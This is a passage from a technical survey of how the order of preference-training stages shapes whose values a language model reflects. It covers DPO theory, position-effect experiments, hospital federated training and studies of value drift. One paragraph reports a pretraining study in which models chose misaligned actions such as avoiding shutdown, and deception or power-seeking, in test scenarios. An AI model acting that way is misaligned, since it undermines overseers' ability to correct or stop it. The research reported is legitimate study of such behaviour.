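The same formula shows how to remove the advantage of later groups. If the first stage goes the whole way, the second halfway, the third a third of the way and the fourth a quarter, the scores after each stage are the plain average of all the groups so far. If the fractions shrink faster, the early groups have the advantage.

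| Fraction covered in stages 1 to 4 | Original model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 20.5% | 11.7% | 6.25% |

For any two consecutive stages, the earlier group has more influence if the later stage's fraction is less than a/(1 + a), where a is the earlier stage's fraction. If the earlier stage goes halfway, the break-even fraction is a third. A single learning-rate schedule that declines across the whole sequence, instead of restarting at each stage, could easily put later stages below this threshold. The last group would then have less influence than the first, purely because of a setting that people usually choose to keep training stable.

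The formula treats every direction in the space of weights alike, but real training doesn't. The weights for features that are common in a group's data change quickly, and those for rare features change slowly, so a stage might overwrite nearly all of what earlier groups taught about tone and hardly touch what they taught about religion. Stopping early and penalising movement more heavily tend to give similar results on a single dataset, but Evron and colleagues show that, for classification, they can lead to different models over a sequence of datasets.

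### How similarity interacts with position

Shared parameters can produce the decay rule even when every stage runs to completion. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) studies a linear model that learns any number of tasks, each once and to convergence. It expresses the final parameters as a sum of the tasks' separate solutions, in which every later task removes the part of a solution that lies in directions it uses. Suppose every pair of tasks overlaps by an amount m, and a new prompt overlaps with each task by m too. On that prompt, a task with j later tasks has a weight of m × (1 − m)^j. If m is ½, four tasks have the familiar weights of 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, from first to last.

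Real tasks overlap to different degrees, so the outcome depends on which ones are trained one after the other. Li and Hiratani derived a formula for the average total error in which a pair of tasks contributes differently depending on which came first, so reordering the tasks generally changes the total. In one case with seven tasks, making the first and second more alike raised the total error, while making the first and last more alike lowered it.

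They drew two rules from this. Training should start with the least typical tasks and end with the most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. When five tasks formed a chain, with each most similar to the ones beside it, following the chain was among the worst orders. The worst order had about seven times the error of the best. Both rules also improved average accuracy in small image-classification networks.

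The mathematics behind the first rule depends on the assumption that tasks share the same underlying targets and differ only in their inputs. That assumption poorly describes groups that disagree, so the rule gives developers little reason to train on unusual groups first and mainstream ones last.

In an invented example, three groups each have one pair. The pairs of two similar groups overlap by 0.6, and the third group's pair overlaps with each of theirs by 0.2. Training starts from zero weights, and every stage runs to convergence. The table gives the total squared error across the groups, first when all three groups want a gap of 1 and then when the third group wants −1 instead.

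| Position of the third group | All want a gap of 1 | Third group wants −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.087 | 0.196 |
| Middle | 0.095 | 0.037 |
| Last | 0.168 | 0.066 |

Putting the unusual group first gives the smallest total when the groups agree, but the largest when the unusual group disagrees, about five times the total from putting it in the middle. The second rule, separating the two similar groups, is more reliable because putting the unusual group between them does well in both cases.

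Even where the first rule works, an order that lowers the total error can shift error from one group to another. When all three groups want a gap of 1, the unusual third group's squared error is 0.050 if it is trained first and zero if it is trained last. The order with the lowest total error is the worst one for this group. Minimising total error is a choice about whose errors count, and Li and Hiratani had no reason to question it because their tasks don't represent different groups of people.

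### A gap that more training does not close

Training each stage for longer does not always fix these problems. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* for a model that goes through DPO and then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example answers. For some datasets, the final model's combined DPO and SFT loss stays above the best achievable value by at least a fixed amount, however long both stages run. This is true for any weighting that gives both losses some importance.

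The proof uses a constructed example with a single weight θ, one prompt for DPO and a different one for SFT. The two losses simplify to

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(5 + θ/2))

SFT loss = log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

Both datasets are in effect unanimous, so DPO alone lowers θ without limit and SFT alone raises it without limit. The average of the two losses does have a finite minimum, at θ = −5, where their gradients cancel. Sequential training moves θ past this point because it applies only one loss at a time. After enough DPO steps followed by the same number of SFT steps, θ ends at zero or above, where the average loss exceeds its minimum by more than 0.25. A longer final SFT stage raises θ further and widens this gap.

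As Fernando and colleagues point out, the two datasets have no contradictory labels and no prompts in common. They conflict only because both prompts depend on the same weight. This makes the example relevant to groups of people, whose datasets may also share few prompts. A real model has billions of weights, though, so it has much more room to accommodate both sides. The theorem shows that a lasting gap is possible, not that it is common or large.

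Their experiments with two objectives suggest that something similar happens in practice. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with five rounds of DPO and then one of SFT was still biased towards SFT. Training with SFT first and DPO last did better on the DPO objective than the methods that trained on both together. These results fit the belief that the last stage has the most influence, but they compare two different kinds of training, and SFT has no reference policy.

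### Why a moving reference weakens these effects

The projection account and the decay rule both assume a fixed reference, so a group's targets don't depend on the model the stage starts from. With a moving reference, the targets are relative to the latest model. In a linear model, this removes the effect of order even when groups share weights and stages stop early.

The reason is visible in how Fernando and colleagues write the DPO loss for a linear model. The loss on a pair with features x depends on the weights only through

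β × (w − w_ref)·x

With a moving reference, w_ref is set to the current weights at the start of each stage, so w − w_ref starts at zero. Each step then depends only on the group's data and the earlier steps in that stage. A stage therefore adds the same change to the weights wherever it falls in the sequence, and the final model is the original plus the sum of these changes. If every stage stops halfway to its own target, each group's contribution is halved, and their relative sizes stay the same. These results hold only if each group keeps its own learning rate and number of steps when it changes position, and there is no other penalty on the weights.

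In the two-group example with a moving reference, group 1's stage adds (1, 0) and group 2's stage adds nothing, whichever goes first. The order therefore no longer matters, but group 2 still ends with a gap of 0.8, although it wanted no change.

Bhandari and colleagues measured small position effects with a moving reference, roughly what a nearly linear model would produce. But language models aren't linear. Changing a network's weights during training also changes how the network responds to further weight changes, so a later stage starts from a slightly different set of features. Order could therefore have an effect even with a moving reference.

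For short stages, the size of the effect follows from a general formula. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, compares one step on dataset A followed by one on B with the same steps in reverse. Let g be the gradient of a dataset's loss, H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and η the step size. Training on A moves the weights by −η g_A, which changes B's gradient by about −η H_B g_A. The same happens the other way round, so the final weights differ by approximately

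η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For the earlier example with fixed targets and a step size of 1, this comes to (−0.64, −0.48), which is exactly the difference between the two outcomes, (0.36, −0.48) and (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, group 1's stage moves the weights a tenth as far, but the difference between the two orders is a hundredth as large. Light training therefore reduces the effect of order more than it reduces what the model learns.

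Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of two preference datasets would give a lower DPO loss on a third. The datasets came from different sources, not different groups of people, and training changed only part of the final layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The prediction was right in 98.9% of 356 cases after one step on each dataset, and in 72.2% after 20 steps. Real training stages run for hundreds or thousands of steps, and a formula for one step may not work there. Kwapong found that a related measure tracked the effect of order over several hundred steps in small image networks, but only when the networks had learned the first task well.

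Most developers also use optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. With momentum, for example, each step follows a running total of recent gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) concludes that this memory makes the effect of reordering examples proportional to the step size instead of its square, so when steps are small the effect is much larger than it would be without the memory. At a common momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient from early in training eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would in a single step, whereas the final gradient has only one step to act. This slightly favours data that come early. The same paper cites measurements in which sensitivity to order collapsed when the optimiser's memory was reset. Developers can reset it by starting each stage with a fresh optimiser.

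## What experiments show when the order is reversed

With a moving reference and a nearly linear model, a dataset should have about the same influence whether it is used first or last. The closest tests of this in language models found small effects of order, but they used different objectives or prompt collections rather than groups of people who disagree.

### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

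Bhandari and colleagues tested four pairs of objectives, including helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, they rewarded verbosity (the amount of detail) in one stage and coherence in the other. PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of its harmlessness examples compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe response, which gives a much stronger training signal. On UltraFeedback, they used instruction-following and honesty, which mostly favour the same responses.

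Every stage used DPO with a moving reference and a β of 0.3. Each stage made one pass through its data, which took 58 to 875 steps. Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers and contain about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the model.

Bhandari and colleagues published the accuracies below. The position effects in the last column are calculated from those accuracies and don't appear in their paper.

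| Objective | Trained first: after its own stage | Trained first: final model | Trained last: final model | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% | −1.7 points |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% | +2.4 points |
| Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% | +3.8 points |
| Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% | +2.8 points |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% | −0.5 points |
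| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% | +1.3 points |
| Instruction-following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% | +0.1 points |
| Honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% | +1.9 points |

On average, an objective did 1.3 points better when its stage came last. Average forgetting was 4.6 points, so using it to estimate the benefit of coming last would have overstated that benefit more than threefold.

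The overestimate is larger still in the reward margin, which is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. On HH-RLHF, later harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228, while later helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by only 23.6%, from 0.925 to 0.707. Training helpfulness last raised its final margin only to 0.283, recovering about a tenth of the loss, so the 68.8% drop is a weaker reason for that order than it looks.

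On PKU-SafeRLHF, the content of the datasets affected the final results more than their order did. Helpfulness reached 67.3% after the model trained on helpfulness alone, but once the model had also trained on harmlessness, it finished at 57.4% or 58.7%, depending on the order. Harmlessness finished between 95% and 96% in both orders. This fits the sum rule, under which a dataset with large scores outweighs one with small scores regardless of order.

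Both objectives in a pair sometimes do better under the same order. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness and then helpfulness produced higher accuracy on both objectives than the reverse order did. The same was true on PKU-SafeRLHF, by smaller amounts. If each of these objectives represented a different group's preferences, both groups would favor the same order. Only on HelpSteer2 did the two objectives clearly favor opposite orders, with each scoring about 3 points higher when trained last. Without HelpSteer2, the average position effect falls from 1.3 points to 0.6.

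### Whether the effects of two stages add up

The sum rule predicts the size of the final margin as well as a position effect of zero. If each stage adds its own changes to the model's log-odds, the final margin on an objective should equal the sum of the margins on that objective after training on each of the two objectives alone. Bhandari and colleagues tested each one-stage model on both objectives, so their results let us check this.

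| Objective | Own stage alone | Other stage alone | Sum | Final margin, trained first | Final margin, trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| Coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
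| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| Instruction-following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| Honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Thirteen of the sixteen final margins are within 15% of the sum, and the other three are within 27%. The sums are calculated from published averages, which can add up even where individual pairs don't. Still, the match is fairly close for a theory that assumes exact or linear training, given that the model has 8 billion parameters and, in three of the four pairs, the stages last a few hundred steps at most.

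Under the last-only rule, an objective trained first should finish with the margin that the other stage produces alone. That margin is negative for four of the eight objectives, yet every final margin is positive. The rule's failure is expected here because these runs used a moving reference. For the same reason, the small position effects are little evidence that order would matter as little for a developer who keeps the original model as the reference throughout.

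Tamine and colleagues tested additivity pair by pair. They trained a separate model on each of several data sources, added up the changes in log-probability, and compared the sum with the change in a model trained on all the sources in stages. The difference was at most twice that between two runs of the same staged training with different random seeds.

### What the averages hide

Average accuracy can stay steady while many individual comparisons change. On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness after harmlessness lowered average accuracy on harmlessness, but the model's preference moved in the right direction on 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs. When the order was reversed, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved during harmlessness training.

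Bhandari and colleagues sorted the test pairs into quarters by how strongly the model favoured the preferred response after its first stage. They measured this by log-probability per token so that long responses didn't dominate. When helpfulness went first on HH-RLHF, the top quarter of helpfulness pairs lost 0.093 on this measure during the harmlessness stage, and the bottom quarter lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, the top quarter gained the most, with increases of 0.805 for instruction-following and 1.027 for honesty, compared with 0.106 and 0.019 for the bottom quarter.

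Some of the loss in the top quarter on HH-RLHF could be regression to the mean, since pairs that score unusually high after one stage will tend to score lower after the next. If the pattern is real, the model could keep most of its average fit to a group's preferences while fitting them less well on the questions where it had followed them most clearly.

Whether a dataset lost anything can also depend on the measure. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness fell by 9.9 points during the harmlessness stage, but the average reward margin almost doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230. Large gains on some pairs can raise the average while a larger number of pairs get worse. Accuracy on verbosity fell by 6.0 points during coherence training, although the per-token measure improved on 60.9% of pairs. The direction of the position effect is more consistent, with the same sign in accuracy and reward margin for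 all eight objectives.

The cause of the forgetting is unclear. If two objectives conflicted directly, their gradients would point in opposite directions, and a training step that improved one would worsen the other. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients at intervals during the second stage and found average angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees in all eight runs. To a first approximation, a step at right angles to an objective's gradient leaves its loss unchanged, yet five of the eight objectives lost accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues suggest indirect causes, such as drift in the model's internal representations or a difference in signal strength. The angles could also be due to noise, because gradients from small batches vary a lot at random, which pushes the measured angle towards 90 degrees even if the objectives conflict.

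They also found that the second stage moved the adapters at right angles to where the first stage had left them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compared the second stage's changes mostly with random starting values, and only slightly with what the first stage had taught the model. LoRA adapters start with random values, and under the default settings of the software they used, adapters of this size would have a length of about 48.9 before any training. After the first stage, the lengths were between 48.8 and 49.4.

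### How large the effects are next to chance

Bhandari and colleagues list a single random seed and report no repeat runs or error bars. A second run in the same order might have differed from the first by as much as the reversed run did.

The test sets contained between 422 and 1,000 pairs, which allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of a position effect would be about 2.2 points on HH-RLHF, 2.4 for verbosity and 3.4 for coherence. None of the eight effects is twice its standard error. The sampling error is probably smaller than this, because both models were tested on the same pairs, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Six of the eight effects favour going last, and eight coin tosses would give six or more heads about 14% of the time.

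An experiment on driving shows how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect of order. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict where road users would go in four kinds of road layout. They did 288 runs, testing all 24 possible orders with four learning algorithms and three repeats. Two of the orders differed only in their last two layouts, yet the ranking of the four algorithms on one measure was exactly reversed between them. The reversal came mostly from random variation on the first layout, before the two orders diverged.

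In that study, order mattered mainly through the choice of starting task. The urban merging dataset was 10 to 25 times smaller than the others, and a network that started with it had an average error of 21.5 metres at the end of that stage, compared with 3.3 metres or less when the network had learned another layout first. After the first stage, the effect of order was comparable to the variation between repeats. By the end of training, the error on urban merging was around one metre regardless of its place in the sequence. Preference training starts from a model that already writes competent answers, so a small group that goes first is unlikely to face the same problem.

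Tamine and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for preference training. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from, such as ShareGPT conversations or TruthfulQA questions. They then trained four language models on sets of three, six and nine sources. For each set they used three orders, including one order and its exact reverse. They also ran one of the orders three times with different seeds to measure how much models differ when the order is the same.

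The experiments compared two models by computing each model's gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected response for each of 512 test pairs, then averaging the absolute difference between the two models' gaps. Across all models and sets, changing the order changed the result by at most twice as much as changing the seed did. Most of these runs used IPO, but repeating the experiment with DPO on two of the models gave similar results.

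A difference "at most twice" as large as the noise could still include a real order effect. If order and noise contribute independently, a difference twice the size of the noise implies an order effect about 1.7 times the size of the noise. The measure also combines test pairs from all the sources and omits the sign of each change, so it doesn't show whether the last source gained at the expense of the others.

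A more serious limitation is that the nine sources don't represent groups with different values. An AI model rated the responses to prompts from every source in UltraFeedback, and Tamine and colleagues used the highest-rated and lowest-rated response to each prompt as the preferred and rejected ones. Reordering the sources is therefore more like reordering the subjects on which one person gives preferences than reordering the preferences of different people.

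The comparison of staged and pooled training on the smallest of the four models is also limited, because each prompt belonged to a single source. Scores from several sources therefore had little chance to add up on the same question, which is where the sum rule and pooled training should differ most. The two procedures rarely ranked test pairs differently. The average difference between them in log-probability gaps was 1.20 times the variation between repeat runs with three sources, 1.28 times with six, and 1.43 times with nine.

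### Ten groups of users

Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, studied a case closer to groups of people, using models that answer questions about images for 50 users with different tastes in areas such as travel and fashion. They found that a model trained on everyone's data together tends to attribute popular tastes to users who don't share them, which they call group preference collapse. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model was right 50% of the time on preferences that at least nine users shared, and 28% on preferences that no more than four shared. Pooled training can therefore serve uncommon preferences badly too, even when the model is told which user is asking.

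PrefMoE, their remedy, stores a separate representation of each user's preferences. To test how changing preferences affect it, they divided the users into ten groups and updated the model ten times. For each update, they changed one group's preferences and trained the model only on that group's new data. Average accuracy across the groups fell from 67.5% before the updates to 60.7% after the tenth. The accuracy of TG-LLaVA, an existing method, fell from 54.1% to 49.6%.

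Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that PrefMoE finished higher but lost more, 6.9 points against 4.6. In a shorter test, they changed the preferences of 30% of users in each of two rounds, and overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points for PrefMoE and 4.1 for TG-LLaVA.

These figures can't show whether a group should want to go last. Lyu and colleagues report only one order, with no reversed sequence for comparison. Each group's preferences also changed partway through, so the decline combines the difficulty of learning new preferences with the loss of old ones. The accuracies appear to cover recognition of people and objects as well as preferences, since the starting values match the paper's overall accuracy. Only about a third of the questions in that evaluation were about preferences.

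The groups also had no need to compete, because the model receives the user's identity with each question and can tailor its answer to the group whose taste that user follows. Groups that share a single model lack this protection, because everyone who asks the same question gets an answer drawn from the same probabilities.

### Hospitals that train one model in turn

Medical researchers have long had a practical reason to train in stages by group. *Federated learning in medicine* explains that models trained on one institution's data often pick up its biases and perform poorly elsewhere, but concerns about privacy and data ownership make it hard to pool patient records. One solution is to send the model from hospital to hospital instead of the records. Each hospital trains it on local data and passes on the updated weights.

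*A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* describes two common versions of weight transfer. In single weight transfer, the model visits each hospital once, as in a sequence of preference stages. In cyclic weight transfer, it makes repeated rounds. The same paper says the existing cyclic algorithm doesn't handle differences between hospitals' data or labels well. *Systematic Review of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Machine Learning From Federated Databases* mentions related work in which Chang and colleagues deployed an image classifier across four medical institutions.

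*HarmonyTM* trained a model to classify Parkinson's disease by sending it in turn to 83 centres, 21 of which had fewer than five datasets each. The model made 30 rounds, with one pass over each centre's data per round, and the order of the centres changed every round to imitate the random shuffling of a pooled dataset. Changing the order also stops any one centre from always being last, although some centre still trains the model last in the final round.

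Other designs give a fixed advantage to one position. *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning* reports on a model for predicting sepsis early, trained in turn on four US patient populations totaling 104,322 patients. The input layer is frozen after training on the first hospital's data, and later training adjusts only the deeper layers. The first hospital's data alone therefore determine how the model initially processes patient data. This may be a reasonable way to prevent forgetting, but the choice of the first hospital deserves some thought.

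Hospitals are an imperfect guide to groups with different values. Whether a patient has sepsis doesn't depend on what the hospital prefers, so one model could in principle fit all the hospitals well. But a model can't satisfy two groups that want opposite replies to the same prompt.

### Order disparity as a measure of fairness

Medical diagnosis was also the example that Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*, used to argue that sensitivity to order is a matter of fairness. If a model is to recognise several diseases, its accuracy on each one shouldn't depend on when that disease happened to appear in training. They proposed measuring this by training in several random orders and taking, for each task, the difference between its best and worst final result:

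disparity of a task = highest performance across orders − lowest performance across orders

The average disparity over all tasks measures overall sensitivity to order, and the maximum is the disparity for the task most affected by order. In a test with ten image-classification tasks and five orders, a network penalised for moving its weights away from those of the previous task had an average disparity of 8.6 points and a maximum of 17.8.

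Training order can't affect separate networks for each task, but their disparity still averaged 1.0 point and reached 2.2. Disparity is the highest result minus the lowest, so noise alone makes it positive on average, and it tends to grow as researchers try more orders. Disparity figures are therefore hard to interpret without repeat runs. With only two orders, disparity is the absolute value of the position effect. It averages 1.8 points across the eight objectives that Bhandari and colleagues tested, with a maximum of 3.8.

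Some continual-learning experiments have found much larger effects. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that, across 50 random orders in each of several domains, final performance varied by 2% to 22%, depending on the domain and the method. Yoon and colleagues also trained a network on three dissimilar image collections in two opposite orders. With the penalty on weight changes, its accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 10.7%, about chance, when they came first and 88.4% when they came last. The small position effects in preference training are therefore not a general property of neural networks, and probably depend on short stages, a capable starting model and a moving reference.

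The same experiment shows that preventing forgetting doesn't necessarily make positions equal. Progressive networks, which freeze what was learned from earlier tasks and add new units for later ones, scored 67.2% on the CIFAR-100 collection when it came first and 41.6% when it came last. Their score on house numbers barely changed, at 96.8% and 96.2%. Protecting earlier tasks gave the first position the advantage on CIFAR-100.

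If position in the training order shouldn't matter, fairness between groups requires low disparity, but low disparity isn't enough. A model that doesn't reflect a minority's preferences under any training order has zero disparity for that minority. The sum rule also has zero disparity, even though it can give a narrow, homogeneous group far more influence than a large, diverse one.

### The experiment with opposed groups

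None of these studies trains one shared model on groups that give opposite labels to the same prompts and then reverses the order. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets in HH-RLHF come closest to this setup, but they share few prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with reversed labels between them. Papers such as *OrthAlign*, *SPO* and *STAGE* compare orders to test the training methods they propose. *Value Drifts*, which tracks the values a model expresses through post-training, is more relevant to the influence of early training.

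A direct test would give two groups the same prompts and responses, and train on their labels in both orders, once with a moving reference and once with a fixed one. Suppose each group prefers its own response 80% of the time, the groups disagree about every pair, β is 1, and the original model is indifferent. Theory then gives the following probabilities for a group's preferred response:

| Reference and length of each stage | If the group goes first | If the group goes last |
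|---|---|---|
| Moving reference, exact training | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed reference, exact training | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed reference, each stage covers half the distance | 41% | 59% |

Even the half-finished stages with a fixed reference produce a difference of 18 percentage points, far more than the position effects measured so far. If an experiment with a fixed reference found a difference of only one or two points, the theory or its application to language models would be wrong. A large effect with a moving reference would be just as informative, because neither the exact theory nor the linear one predicts it.

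Each condition would need several seeds, and the groups would need equal amounts of data and the same number of steps, so that position in the training order was the only difference. A second version could make one group's dataset four times as large and train on it for four times as many steps, as would happen if a developer made one pass through each dataset. Detecting small effects would also require larger test sets than those used so far. An experiment would need more than 9,000 test pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy around 60%, if the two models' errors were unrelated. It would need fewer if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

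A developer could use the labels from Agarwal and colleagues' synthetic survey comparisons for the prompts on which two countries disagree most. The first version of the experiment would require little more than running existing training code in both orders, with each choice of reference. Synthetic labels may exaggerate how consistently the people of a country differ from their neighbours, so a positive result would need a follow-up with real annotators.

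## When early training outweighs later training

Preference training is one of the last stages of training a model, after pretraining and usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In several recent experiments, it changed models' answers to contested questions very little. If the last stage generally outweighed earlier ones, preference data would determine those answers.

### Fine-tuning sets a model's stances

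In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), through SFT and then preference training. At regular checkpoints, each model answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of eleven topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

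Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the average probability of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of neutral answers by 0.01 and of supportive ones by 0.15.

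The difference matches the training data. Of the WildChat conversations relevant to the eleven topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat examples (62% of a sample of 500) were refusals rather than balanced discussions. The model's caution about immigration therefore came largely from GPT-3.5's tendency to decline such questions, although nobody built WildChat to teach values.

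Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with three algorithms: DPO, PPO (the reinforcement-learning method used in classic RLHF) and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The stances mostly stayed where SFT had left them. On UltraFeedback, the median change in a stance's probability was 0.10 across the three topics in their main comparison. They call the drift minimal, which is a little too strong, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had changed support for immigration.

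In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger models. They applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions.

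### Why the later stage changed so little

*Value Drifts* attributes this to the preference data, which contained little disagreement about values. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Under the sum rule, labels that don't favour one stance over another don't change the odds set by SFT. For the same reason, the small position effects that Bhandari and colleagues measured on these two datasets are limited evidence about groups with opposing values.

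To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of clearly contrasting responses. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting response was labeled as preferred in one set of runs, and the opposing response in another. The table gives the average change in the probability of the preferred stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat, calculated from the published results for the eleven topics.

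| Algorithm | Learning rate | Labels prefer opposing | Labels prefer supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0000005 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | +0.49 | +0.42 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | +0.01 | +0.17 |

With DPO, the later stage could almost completely replace what SFT had taught. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 in about 890 training steps. On UltraFeedback, DPO with the same settings, including the learning rate, changed no stance on abortion by more than 0.13 in about 5,700 steps. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the content of the data made the difference.

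The comparison between algorithms is much weaker. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for leaving the reference policy, and SimPO's to its fixed target margin, beyond which the training signal fades. But DPO's learning rate was twenty times higher than that of the other two. Suppose each step at the higher rate closed 1% of the remaining distance to a group's scores. After 890 steps, the model would have covered almost all of the distance, but at a twentieth of that rate it would have covered only 36%. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the learning rate and how much from the algorithms themselves.

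Other results in the same paper also count against the idea that PPO always preserves earlier values. In models that began with Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO reportedly raised the opposing stance by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. However, the paper reports identical magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong. If the figures are correct for either model, PPO can change stances substantially.

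Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and only partly shifts it towards others. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO moved support further than opposition, by an average of 0.44 compared with 0.23, but in Llama, opposition moved slightly further on average. Multiplying odds would produce some asymmetry anyway, because a twentyfold increase in the odds of a stance raises its probability from 30% to 90%, but from 5% to only 51%.

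*Value Drifts* and the Gemini study both show that later preference training can leave earlier values in place. Neither study put SFT last, so they can't measure how much going first increased or reduced SFT's influence.

### What survives from pretraining

Pretraining is earlier still and uses far more data than any later stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the pretraining data contained about AI systems. They asked the models how an AI assistant would act in situations where a harmful choice, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful to it. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% when about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well.

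All four models then received the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. Under a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were then 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with the added documents, so post-training had not removed the difference. But Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while their test concerned deception and power-seeking. As with UltraFeedback, the later data contained little about the behaviour being tested.

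The effect of early training can also reverse after later training. A model that had seen extra documents about AI systems behaving badly started with a misalignment rate of 51%, higher than the ordinary model's, but after post-training its rate was lower than the ordinary model's. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target.

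Pretraining can even affect how a developer measures a group's preferences. Developers usually make the reward model for RLHF by adapting a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of reward models with the same data and settings, one built from Llama and one from Gemma. The models then scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships.

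The gap narrowed early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When dataset size was varied, substantially reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. A group's scores depended on the starting model, which they wouldn't in exact training, probably because ordinary preference data contain few comparisons that bear on such questions, so the starting model influences the scores that the labels don't determine. A group with a small dataset could therefore get scores that partly reflect the base model's leanings instead of the group's own.

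Evidence on politics is suggestive but harder to interpret. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances in training documents with those of three families of open models on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models had these stances before post-training and kept them afterwards. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the SFT data, where the ratio was 6.3 to 1. Because the later training leaned the same way as pretraining, the study doesn't show whether the stances would have survived later training that opposed them.

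### Resistance and rebound

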